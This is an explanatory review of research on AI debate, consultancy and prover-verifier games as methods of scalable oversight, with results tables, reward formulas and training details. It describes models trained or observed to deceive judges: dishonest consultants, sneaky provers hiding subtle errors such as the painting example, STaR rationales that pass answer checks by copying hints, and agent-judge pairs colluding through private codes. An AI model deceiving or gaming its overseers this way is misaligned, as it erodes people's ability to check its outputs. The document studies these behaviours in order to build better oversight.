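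Some answers are easier to defend than others, so when two different debaters compete, they debate each question twice and swap answers in between. Suppose the judge's confidence in debater X is 0.9 when X argues for the correct answer and 0.3 when X argues for the distractor. Its opponent Y gets 0.7 for the correct answer and 0.1 for the distractor. Each debater wins with the correct answer, but X averages 0.6 and Y averages 0.4, so X is the better debater on this question. Arnesen and colleagues score their tournaments this way.

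The order of the speeches also needs balancing. Language model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, sometimes reversed its verdict with great confidence when they swapped the positions, so they had the judge read every debate in both orders. Arnesen and colleagues randomised the order. In both experiments the debaters wrote their speeches for a round at the same time, so neither had the advantage of replying last. Michael and colleagues let human debaters take turns after the opening statements, but hid each speech from the judge until both were finished, because the debater with the wrong answer often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed which answer was wrong.

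Arnesen and colleagues train the debater on both sides of each question, so it argues for the correct answer exactly as often as for the distractor.

### What the debaters know and where the answer key enters

Neither debater needs to know whether its answer is correct, since the rewards depend only on the judge's confidence. The instructions include the debater's assigned answer and its opponent's, but not which is correct. The debaters may work this out from the story.

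Khan and colleagues advise against giving the wrong side special instructions, such as how to deceive. A model that learns it is defending a falsehood is more likely to concede, and the two sides might come to write in subtly different ways, which would reveal to the judge which side is wrong. It would also be impossible to know which debater should receive the instructions on a question nobody can answer.

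The researchers still need the key to choose the pair. It also helps them choose the questions, since they keep only those that careful readers answered correctly. Michael and colleagues assign the answers, instead of letting debaters choose as Irving and his colleagues had proposed, precisely because they want a guarantee that one side is right and the other wrong. According to *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, earlier published experiments with language models had never trained debaters that could choose their position. (The proposer and critic that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 need no such pair.)

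If a claim is either true or false, a trainer can assign "true" to one agent and "false" to the other without an answer key, because one of the two answers must be right.

The answer key may contain mistakes. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked their debaters whether the official answer was correct. The debaters called 10% of the questions ambiguous and thought the official answer was wrong for another 3%. From these ratings, the researchers estimate that a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%.

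### Consultancy and its built-in ceiling

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline to find out what the opponent contributes to debate. The judge still sees both answers but talks to only one agent, which has a 50% chance of defending the correct one. They designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training chatbots on human ratings. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF rewards answers that merely sound true. A chatbot might be right more than half the time, but the even split makes consultancy comparable with debate.

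Consultancy has an arithmetic limit that debate does not share. Let $w_c$ be how often the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is correct, and $w_i$ how often the judge accepts it when it is wrong. With equal numbers of both,

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{w_c + w_i}{2}, \qquad \text{judge accuracy} = \frac{w_c + (1 - w_i)}{2}.$$

If a consultant wins 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy can be at most 60%, and it reaches 60% only if the judge accepts every correct answer and 80% of the wrong ones. A consultant who always wins leaves the judge at 50%. Once the win rate passes 50%, a more persuasive consultant lowers the highest accuracy the judge can reach. In a debate between two copies of the same model, one copy wins whenever the other loses. Their combined win rate is therefore always 50%, however persuasive the model becomes, and doesn't limit the judge's accuracy.

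### People as debaters, and a first attempt at training

In earlier experiments with human debaters, debates of one or two turns did not help judges who could also skim the text for 90 seconds. Michael and colleagues gave their judges no access to the text but let them ask questions and continue the debate for as long as they wanted, with a small penalty for each extra round. Their 19 participants included 12 students from New York University's debate team. The researchers also tested GPT-4 as a debater and consultant, always with human judges. The table gives judge accuracy over 413 sessions.

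| | People arguing | GPT-4 arguing |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 80% |

Debate did significantly better than consultancy when people argued ($p = 0.04$), although the researchers added consultancy partway through the project and the mix of participants changed over time. The difference was not significant when GPT-4 argued.

GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it was the consultant, judges chose the correct answer 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong one and 74% of the time if it argued for the correct one. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of cases. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which was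 the most common problem. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to fix the problem of overlooked evidence, and better consultants to make it even harder for judges to get the evidence they need.

In the same year, Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained debaters on such pairs with reinforcement learning. The debaters were versions of Claude 2 and wrote one speech each, without seeing the other's. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the raw scores that the judge model gives to the two answers, the debater defending A received $\ell_A - \ell_B$ and the debater defending B received the negative of that. (He first added a reward for general writing quality, but it turned out to be unnecessary.)

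Training made the debaters more persuasive. Judge accuracy on 500 new questions also rose, from 73.1% to 77.7%, but this was because Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debaters, using the correct answers to 1,586 other questions. For a given judge, stronger debaters had no strong effect on accuracy. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers was right about 67% of the time, which makes the starting accuracy of 73.1% less impressive. Evidently, the wording can still give the answer away when one answer is correct and the other is a distractor.

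### More persuasive debaters without training

Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive without changing their weights. Their main method was best-of-N sampling, in which the debater wrote $N$ versions of a speech and a copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story or the answer key, picked the most persuasive one. In some versions of the method, a critic also suggested improvements. With GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and $N = 16$, judges reached the following accuracies.

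| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story scored 92.5%.

The researchers also wanted to know whether persuasiveness helps the correct side more than the wrong side. They ran a tournament with 20 debaters and gave each an Elo rating, the measure of skill that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win with probability

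$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}},$$

which is 64% for a lead of 100 points. Each debater also got separate ratings for correct and wrong answers. Debaters did better with the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings. When copies of the same debater argued against each other on new questions, judges were more accurate if the debater had a higher rating.

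Consultants showed the opposite pattern. As best-of-N sampling made them more persuasive, those arguing for the wrong answer gained more than those arguing for the correct one, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suspect that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve on wrong ones. But part of the fall follows from how often the judge agreed with the consultants. Arnesen and colleagues point out that it agreed with the strongest ones more than 90% of the time, and at that rate its accuracy could not exceed about 60%. They also find it unclear whether stronger debaters still improve judge accuracy once they reach the level of GPT-4.

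Language-model judges were more accurate when Khan and colleagues allowed debaters only quotations than when they allowed both quotations and arguments, and accuracy fell when they allowed only arguments. So free text helped the wrong side more than the correct one, and the advantage of arguing for the correct answer depended on evidence that the judge could trust.

In a later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 on which they already had opinions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

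### Training a small model to debate

Arnesen and colleagues asked whether training would improve judge accuracy the way sampling had. Their debater was a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, that can read a whole story. Two copies debated in two turns. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then replied.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. It was overconfident at first, and it agreed with consultants 72% of the time even before they were trained to be persuasive. To correct both faults, the researchers fine-tuned it on 1,611 debates and consultancies from the two earlier QuALITY experiments, using the human judges' verdicts and confidence as targets. About a tenth of those verdicts were wrong, so the answer key did not determine the debaters' rewards, even through the judge's training. The judge stayed fixed while the debaters learned.

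Llama 3 first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo, mixed with general instruction-following examples. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced the starting model for self-play.

The researchers then generated pairs of speeches for the model to learn from. For each debate, they chose one copy as the target. The target wrote two opening speeches and its opponent wrote one, which made two versions of the debate. The target then wrote two replies in each version, and the judge read the four finished transcripts. A reply's score was the judge's confidence in the target at the end of that transcript, and an opening speech's score was the average over the two transcripts that contained it.

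Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.8 and 0.6 in the transcripts that begin with the first opening speech, and 0.5 and 0.4 in those that begin with the second. The opening speeches then score the averages, 0.7 and 0.45. Each branching rollout provides three comparisons, one between opening speeches and two between replies. With both sides as targets on 1,252 questions, this makes $3 \times 2 \times 1{,}252 = 7{,}512$ preference pairs per iteration. Each of the two iterations started from the SFT model and trained on all the pairs collected so far.

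The two speeches in a comparison always defend the same answer to the same question and follow the same earlier speeches, so the debater never gets credit just for having the easier side.

### A loss that uses the judge's confidence

To learn from these pairs, the researchers modified direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. Let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be two speeches written in response to the same prompt $x$. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the fixed model it started from. DPO derives the model's own preference from how much training has changed the probability of each speech:

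$$P_\theta(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The constant $\beta$, here 0.5, controls how strongly training holds the model close to its starting point.

Ordinary DPO pushes this preference towards 1 for the better speech, however small the difference. A speech that scored 0.51 counts as much better than one that scored 0.50. Arnesen and colleagues use the rewards $r$ to set a graded target instead:

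$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma(\gamma\, r(y_0) - \gamma\, r(y_1)).$$

With $\gamma = 7$, their value for debate, the opening speeches in the example get a target of 0.85. The replies that scored 0.8 and 0.6 get a target of 0.80, and those that scored 0.5 and 0.4 get 0.67. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = H(P, P_\theta) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the target and the model's preference, which is smallest when the two agree. The second is a small fine-tuning loss, with $\alpha = 0.005$, that makes the better speech $y_w$ more likely. (The printed formula has $+\alpha\,\pi_\theta(y_w)$ here, which would have the opposite effect if taken literally, but the researchers describe the term as an ordinary fine-tuning loss.)

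The reward could be the judge's confidence $C$, its logarithm, or its logit, $\log \frac{C}{1-C}$. Michael and colleagues scored their human debaters by the logarithm, and Radhakrishnan's difference of scores is a logit. The three options differ in which improvements in $C$ they reward most, as this calculation shows (before the rescaling by $\gamma$).

| Change in the judge's confidence | Gain in confidence | Gain in its logarithm | Gain in its logit |
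|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 0.09 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
| From 50% to 60% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| From 90% to 99% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 |

The logarithm mostly rewards slightly raising a very low confidence. The logit does too, but it also rewards raising a high confidence to near certainty. Plain confidence rewards both changes about equally.

After one iteration, the model trained with the logarithm beat the SFT model in 79% of matches and a model trained with ordinary DPO in 67%. The model trained with the logit beat them in 76% and 71%. Against the model trained with plain confidence, the two won only 41% and 42% of matches, so the researchers used plain confidence in the main experiment. They compared the rewards by win rate, which doesn't show which one would make the judge most accurate.

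### What the debaters and consultants learned

The researchers tested models from different stages of training on 433 new questions. The debaters' win rate against models from other stages rose from 31% for the SFT model to 67% for the fully trained one. In direct matches, the fully trained debater beat the SFT model 82.5% of the time. The consultant, which trained alone with the same method, started with a win rate of 36%. Arnesen and colleagues give its final win rate as 50% in one place and 52% in another. Both figures are near the rate at which the arithmetic ceiling on accuracy is highest, so this comparison is fairer to consultancy than the one with an agreeable judge.

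Judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with fully trained debaters than with the SFT model, but showed no trend with consultants. The paper reports $p < 10^{-6}$ for the increase with debaters, which is surprisingly small for 433 questions, since with one debate per question each accuracy would have a standard error of about 2 points. The test presumably pools many debates, so it may be stronger evidence about these particular questions than about new ones.

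Debate could be ahead only because the judge hears both sides. To check this, the researchers added two stronger versions of consultancy, both using the same consultant model. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. The accuracies are averages over all stages of training.

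| Format | Judge accuracy | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | There is a case for both answers |
| Double consultancy | 75% | The judge can compare the two cases directly |
| Debate | 77% | The agents trained against an opponent and can reply to it |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate therefore come from letting the judge hear and compare both sides, which does not require debate training. Only the other two points could come from the training or from the replies, and this table does not show how much each contributes.

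After full training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the SFT model, while consultants quoted 70% fewer, although the consultants' decrease was barely significant because the numbers varied so much. The consultants also became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech had already appeared in the first.

The researchers then had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. Across the stages of training, the two judges' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the debaters learned generally persuasive habits while the consultants learned what worked on one particular judge. But the consultants' win rates covered a much narrower range, from 36% to about 50%, which tends to lower a correlation. An untrained judge may also be inclined to agree with any consultant, as GPT-4-Turbo was.

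### Does an opponent discourage cheap persuasion?

Arnesen and colleagues think debaters and consultants learn different behavior because only debaters face an opponent during training. A consultant can succeed with repetition and bold claims, but in a debate these may look weak next to a speech with better evidence. A debater would then learn to find evidence instead.

The original case for debate rested on refutation, so it is odd that the opponent's replies hardly mattered. Judges were as accurate after one turn, before anyone had replied, as after two. Khan and colleagues had also found that extra rounds did not make judges more accurate.

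The explanation can still hold if the opponent has its effect on the judge, not on the debater. In a one-turn debate, the debater cannot see or answer the other speech, but the judge reads both before setting the reward. Training against an opponent could therefore change which speeches get a high reward, even if neither debater refutes the other.

Arnesen and colleagues tested this by training separate models for a single turn. In both a one-turn debate and a double consultancy, the judge sees two independent speeches side by side, so the only difference is how the models trained. At the start of training, judges were equally accurate with both. From halfway through training, they were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant except against the final consultant. This is better evidence for the explanation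 than the two-point gap in the main experiment, because one-turn debates have no replies that could have caused the difference.

A simple model (not from the paper) shows what the judge must be doing for the explanation to work. Suppose every speech has a fixed persuasive force $s$, and the judge weighs the two sides by subtraction:

$$\log \frac{p_J(a)}{1 - p_J(a)} = s_a - s_b.$$

A trick that adds 0.5 to $s_a$ therefore raises the log-odds by 0.5 no matter what the opponent wrote, and it would do the same for a consultant. When both debaters use the trick, its effects cancel out and the judge's accuracy does not suffer, but a debater who gave it up alone would do worse.

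An opponent can discourage a trick only if the trick works less well when the other speech is better. For instance, the judge might ignore an unsupported claim only after seeing that the other side has a quotation. The debaters' growing use of quotes and the one-turn experiment are both consistent with this.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that an agent without an opponent comes to rely on persuasion rather than evidence. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted 402 characters of the story per round, while two human debaters together quoted 362. The researchers suggest that consultants have to offer evidence because judges do not trust a lone consultant's claims. Their judges could also ask for more quotes, unlike the judge in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues. A sceptical judge who asks questions may partly substitute for an opponent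 by pressing the consultant for evidence.

Khan and colleagues also selected better speeches without a live opponent. When the selecting model compared versions of a speech, the opponent's speech for that round was a placeholder containing only a claim to be right. Debaters whose speeches were selected this way still made judges more accurate when they faced each other. Picking the best of 16 speeches is much milder than training, though, and may not give a model the chance to develop bad habits.

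The one-turn result is limited because one-turn consultants also seemed to improve the judge's accuracy as they became more persuasive, although the trend was not significant. The final consultant was also not clearly worse than the debaters. In the main experiment, the researchers tuned $\gamma$ and the learning rate separately for debaters and consultants, so their training differed in more than whether they had an opponent.

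The researchers also split the questions by difficulty. They counted a question as easy if the SFT debater chose to argue for the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time, and as hard otherwise. On easy questions, judges were right in 82.5% of debates and 82.2% of double consultancies. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7% and 62.0%. Almost all of debate's lead over double consultancy therefore came from questions on which the debater tended to prefer the wrong answer.

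## Assigning by the answer key

In the paired debates, the answer key determines which two answers the agents debate, but a coin toss determines who defends which one. Other training methods also use the key to assign the roles. The simplest always assigns the agent the correct answer. More elaborate ones train an agent on both sides and tell it which side it is on.

### Evidence for the known answer

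In *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) set out to train a model to pick out the sentences that support the correct answer to an exam question. RACE and DREAM had no labels for such sentences, so the researchers made them from the answer key. Their program gives a weight of 1 to every word in the correct option, 0.1 to every word that appears only in the question, and 0 to all other words. It then chooses up to three sentences that together cover the most weight, counting each word once. In the fire question, a sentence containing "carelessness" would gain 1 for that word, and a sentence that only mentions "fires" would gain 0.1.

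The first GPT model, from 2018, then learned to predict which sentences the program had chosen. The researchers also corrected the labels with rules of thumb, for instance that neighbouring sentences tend to have the same label. Another copy of GPT answered the questions using only the selected sentences.

| What the answering model reads | Accuracy on RACE |
|---|---|
| Three random sentences | 49.9% |
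| Full passage | 56.8% |
| Three sentences from the trained extractor | 58.9% |
| Up to three sentences chosen with the answer key | 72.8% |

The last row is 14 points above the trained extractor, but some of this gap probably comes from the selection revealing the answer. If every sentence on the page was chosen because it shares words with one option, a model can find that option by counting shared words. Only the extractor can be used on questions without an answer key.

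The extractor reads a sentence, the question and all the options, but no option is marked, so it can't be told to support "dry grass". Its input could include a mark on one option, as Perez and colleagues did for their evidence agents, but correct-only training would always mark the right answer. The model might learn to ignore the mark and look for evidence of whatever seems true, or it might learn to quote the sentences that share the most words with the marked option, which would work just as well for a wrong option. Wang and colleagues had no need to support wrong answers and did not test this.

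### Explanations written with the answer as a hint

Correct-only assignment also appears in methods that teach models to reason. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on its own step-by-step explanations, or rationales. The model tries every training question, and the researchers keep a rationale if its final answer matches the key. When the model fails, they show it the question again with the correct answer marked and ask for a rationale that leads there. They then remove the hint and train the model as if it had found the rationale by itself. They repeat the process with the improved model.

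Without hints, the loop approximately maximises

$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(\hat r_i, \hat y_i) \sim p(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\big],$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ the model's rationale and answer. Attempts with a wrong answer contribute nothing to the gradient, so the model learns nothing from a question that it always gets wrong. The hint solves this by drawing rationales from $p(r \mid x, y)$ instead of $p(r \mid x)$.

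| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no rationales | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| Rationales without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| Rationales with hints where needed | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The hints helped on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, where hinted rationales covered 8.5% of the training questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, they covered only 0.5%, and the gain was 0.6 points, or about eight test questions. The hints were most useful for addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with hints.

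The problem with training an advocate this way is that the model can pass the check on the final answer by copying the hint. One of the examples that showed GPT-J how to use a hint asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The rationale states that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checking out, and that "grocery cart" makes the most sense. The rationale would read equally well with "fruit basket", another of the options, in place of "grocery cart". Zelikman and colleagues found that trained models also wrote rationales like this, which claim that the question implies the answer without explaining why. Questions with few options let many poor rationales through because guesses are often right. Zelikman and colleagues call filtering these out an open problem.

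A model trained this way has only practised arguing for correct answers. Its training never rewarded it for making a weak case look weak, so if someone later asks it to argue for an unverified answer, a fluent rationale is little evidence that the answer is right. A later method, V-STaR, uses the wrong attempts that STaR discards. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), V-STaR trains a separate model to check answers, using pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and this improved test accuracy by 4 to 17% on code and maths with LLaMA 2 models.

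### Selecting words for a true or a false label

When an agent and a judge train together and are rewarded only when the judge is right, they may also develop a private code. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang et al., 2019) describes this problem in systems where an agent selects a few words from a review and a judge uses them to decide whether the review is positive or negative. The agent can select a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one. The judge then classifies every review correctly, but the punctuation doesn't explain why a review is positive or negative.

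The researchers prevent this by adding an agent that argues for a false label. For the label "positive", a factual generator selects words from reviews that are positive, and a counterfactual generator selects words from reviews that are negative. The judge sees only the selected words $Z$ and estimates the probability $d(Z)$ that they come from the factual generator. It minimises

$$-P(\text{pos})\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log d(Z^f) \mid \text{pos}\big] - P(\text{neg})\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - d(Z^c)) \mid \text{neg}\big],$$

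where $Z^f$ and $Z^c$ are the factual and counterfactual selections. Both generators try to raise $d$. A mirror-image game runs for the label "negative". The answer key therefore decides which generator handles a review and which verdict counts as right.

Suppose commas appear in 95% of reviews of either kind, while "excellent" appears in 30% of positive and 5% of negative ones. If the factual generator selects commas, the counterfactual generator can copy it exactly, and the judge can only guess. If the factual generator selects "excellent", its opponent can match it in at most 5% of negative reviews, because it cannot select a word that isn't there. Chang and colleagues prove this for reviews treated as unordered collections of words that occur independently of each other, given the label. The best counterfactual generator selects word $i$ with probability

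$$\min\{\,P(\text{factual generator selects } i \mid \text{pos}),\; P(i \text{ appears} \mid \text{neg})\,\},$$

so the factual generator does best with words that are much more common in positive reviews.

One network serves as both generators for a given label, with the true label as an extra input. The true label of a new review is unknown, so the researchers always run the factual mode, whichever label they want evidence for. They justify this by noting that both modes favor the same words at the game's equilibrium.

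One of their baselines assigns one agent to each option, although they don't describe it this way. It has a generator for "positive" and another for "negative", and both train on all reviews to convince a fixed judge. On Amazon book reviews, 68.7% of the words the game-trained system selected for the true label were in passages that supported it, compared with 64.5% for this baseline. For the false label the figures were 72.2% and 70.2%, but the baseline selected almost twice as much text and found more of the relevant passages. The comparison slightly favours assigning by the answer key, although the two systems also differ in whether the judge keeps learning.

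A generator given a false label can select text that is off topic. One beer review praises the beer's appearance. Given the label "positive", the generator selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention", but given "negative" it selected "really light body like water", from the reviewer's remarks on how the beer feels in the mouth. In hotel reviews about cleanliness, the selections persuaded people of the wrong sentiment 69% of the time, but often with words about another aspect of the hotel.

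### A judge that has never met a false claim

Correct-only training also affects what a judge can learn. Let $b$ be the base rate, and $e$ the argument that the judge reads. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the argued answer is correct are

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid e)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid \text{correct})}{P(e \mid \text{wrong})} \cdot \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

If every agent defends the correct answer, $b = 1$. The training data then contain no examples from which to estimate $P(e \mid \text{wrong})$, and a judge that accepts everything makes no errors on them.

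Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, observed this in the paper that introduced the prover-verifier game. The prover is an agent that sends a message about the input, and the verifier is a weaker judge that learns alongside it. The prover argues for "yes" every time. When "yes" is correct it helps the verifier, and when "no" is correct it has to deceive. With $z$ for the prover's message and $y$ for the correct answer, the losses are

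$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verifier}} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_v(y \mid x, z)], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{prover}} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_v(\text{yes} \mid x, z)].$$

Assigning "yes" doesn't require the key, but training the verifier does.

In one of their tasks, a small picture contains a plus sign and the verifier must decide whether it is blue. The verifier can examine only part of the picture, so the prover sends coordinates to tell it where to look. In a control condition, the prover always argued for the correct answer. The researchers then froze each verifier and trained a prover to get a "yes" out of it by any means. Both verifiers still accepted every true "yes". The verifier from the game also rejected every false one, but the verifier from the control condition rejected none. (The researchers mostly call this score precision, but in the captions of their tables they also call it specificity.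 It must be specificity, because a verifier that accepts true claims cannot have a precision of zero.)

The game aims for two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is "no". Whether training achieves both depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best choice is to reveal nothing. Suppose half the answers are "yes". If the prover's messages are useless, the verifier says "yes" with probability 0.5, and the prover's loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. If the messages are informative, the verifier might say "yes" with probability 0.9 when the answer is "yes" and 0.1 when it is "no", which raises the prover's average loss to 1.20. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits first, before it sees the particular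 problem, the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

### The helpful and the sneaky prover

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to school maths with models from the GPT-4 family. The goal was legibility, meaning solutions that people can check easily. The prover has to find the answer itself as well as argue for it, so "always argue for yes" no longer works as an assignment. Instead, one model plays either of two roles, each with probability one half. In the helpful role it should convince the verifier with a correct solution, and in the sneaky role with an incorrect one.

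Let $v$ be the verifier's score for a solution, between 0 and 1. Let $q$ be 1 if the solution fits the role, meaning correct for the helpful prover or incorrect for the sneaky one, and 0 otherwise. The prover's reward $r(v, q)$ must satisfy

$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0) \text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 1) \text{ whenever } v_1 > v_2.$$

Fitting the role therefore always comes first, and among solutions that fit, the more convincing one earns more. The verifier's loss is the average error of its scores, with half the solutions from each role:

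$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(v(x, h), c_h)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(v(x, s), c_s)\big].$$

Here $h$ and $s$ are the helpful and sneaky solutions to problem $x$, $c_h$ and $c_s$ are 1 if the corresponding solution is correct and 0 if not, and $\ell$ is a loss such as cross-entropy. Both objectives depend on the answer key, through $q$ and through $c$.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with the verifier moving first exists exactly when the system is complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts every solution. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get an incorrect solution accepted. Soundness follows because, if the verifier gave a positive score to a wrong solution, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to it, so the system would not be at equilibrium. The proof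 assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which isn't true of language models, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the equilibrium.

In practice, training alternates. Each round starts with the verifier, which learns from pairs of a correct solution $z_c$ and an incorrect one $z_w$ to the same problem. Its loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(V(x, z_c) - V(x, z_w))\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x, z)^2\big],$$

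where $V$ is a score without upper or lower limit and the second term keeps scores near zero. (The printed formula lacks the first minus sign.) The solutions come from the starting model and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning against this fixed verifier, on other problems. Both models restart from their original weights in the next round, so the rounds differ only in the solutions that the verifier learns from.

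The sneaky prover is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, but not which wrong answer to reach. It can therefore look for the wrong answer with the most convincing solution, whereas a debater on QuALITY has to defend the distractor it receives. However, the sneaky prover doesn't know the right answer, so it must solve the problem itself, both to be sure its own answer is wrong and to build a solution that goes wrong at only one point.

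### One problem, four rewards

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) includes a problem that can illustrate the rewards. Visitors to a library borrowed 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. How many did they borrow in total? The answer is 42 + 126 = 168. A tempting wrong answer is 126, which leaves out yesterday's books.

Kirchner and colleagues tried two role-dependent rewards based on the verifier's raw score $V$. The one they prefer, signed relative convincingness, subtracts the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem from $V$ to get $V'$. If $V'$ is positive, the reward is $V'$ for a solution that fits the role and $-V'$ for one that doesn't. If $V'$ is zero or negative, the reward is $-1$ whether or not the solution fits. The alternative, correctness-gated convincingness, is $V$ for a solution that fits the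 role and $-2$ otherwise.

If the batch average is 0.2, a convincing solution with $V = 0.6$ gets $V' = 0.4$, and an unconvincing one with $V = -0.2$ gets $V' = -0.4$.

| Role | Answer given | $q$ | Signed, convincing | Signed, unconvincing | Gated, convincing | Gated, unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 168 | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Helpful | 126 | 0 | −0.4 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
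| Sneaky | 168 | 0 | −0.4 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Sneaky | 126 | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The gated reward meets the theory's condition that every solution that fits the role earns more than every solution that doesn't. The signed reward breaks this condition, because a helpful prover earns −0.4 for a convincing wrong solution and −1 for an unconvincing correct one. Kirchner and colleagues designed it this way to put convincingness first, and it worked better.

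They suspect that the gated reward failed because the prover's style came to differ between its two roles. The prover is told its role, and its helpful solutions are mostly correct while its sneaky ones are mostly wrong. If the two also differ in style, the verifier can identify the role without checking any maths. With the gated reward, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout training. With the signed reward, its accuracy was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance in the last. Khan and colleagues had warned of the same problem when they advised against giving special instructions to the debater on the wrong side.

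### Accuracy, and how well people could check it

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover for correct answers alone, to see what happens without a verifier. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct were noticeably less accurate on these solutions than on the starting model's. The drop was largest for problems the prover could not solve reliably, where checking matters most.

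The game avoided this. Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and it solved many more problems. These results come from the main human study, in which 75 people made almost 16,000 judgements on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The result is surprising because the prover was trained only to convince a small language model, not a person.

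The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. The tax may be smaller than this, because the helpful prover used the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the reader. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that one model could solve the problem in any way that works, and another could then write up the solution. They also could have stopped the correctness-only training early, while that prover's solutions were still readable.

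The sneaky solutions also improved. An early one, about a boy selling lemonade, contains speculation about his motives and family. A later one is about two people who share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, where a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The setup is correct, but 1,150 ÷ 400 comes out as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75. People caught fewer sneaky solutions in later rounds, but this was a pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result.

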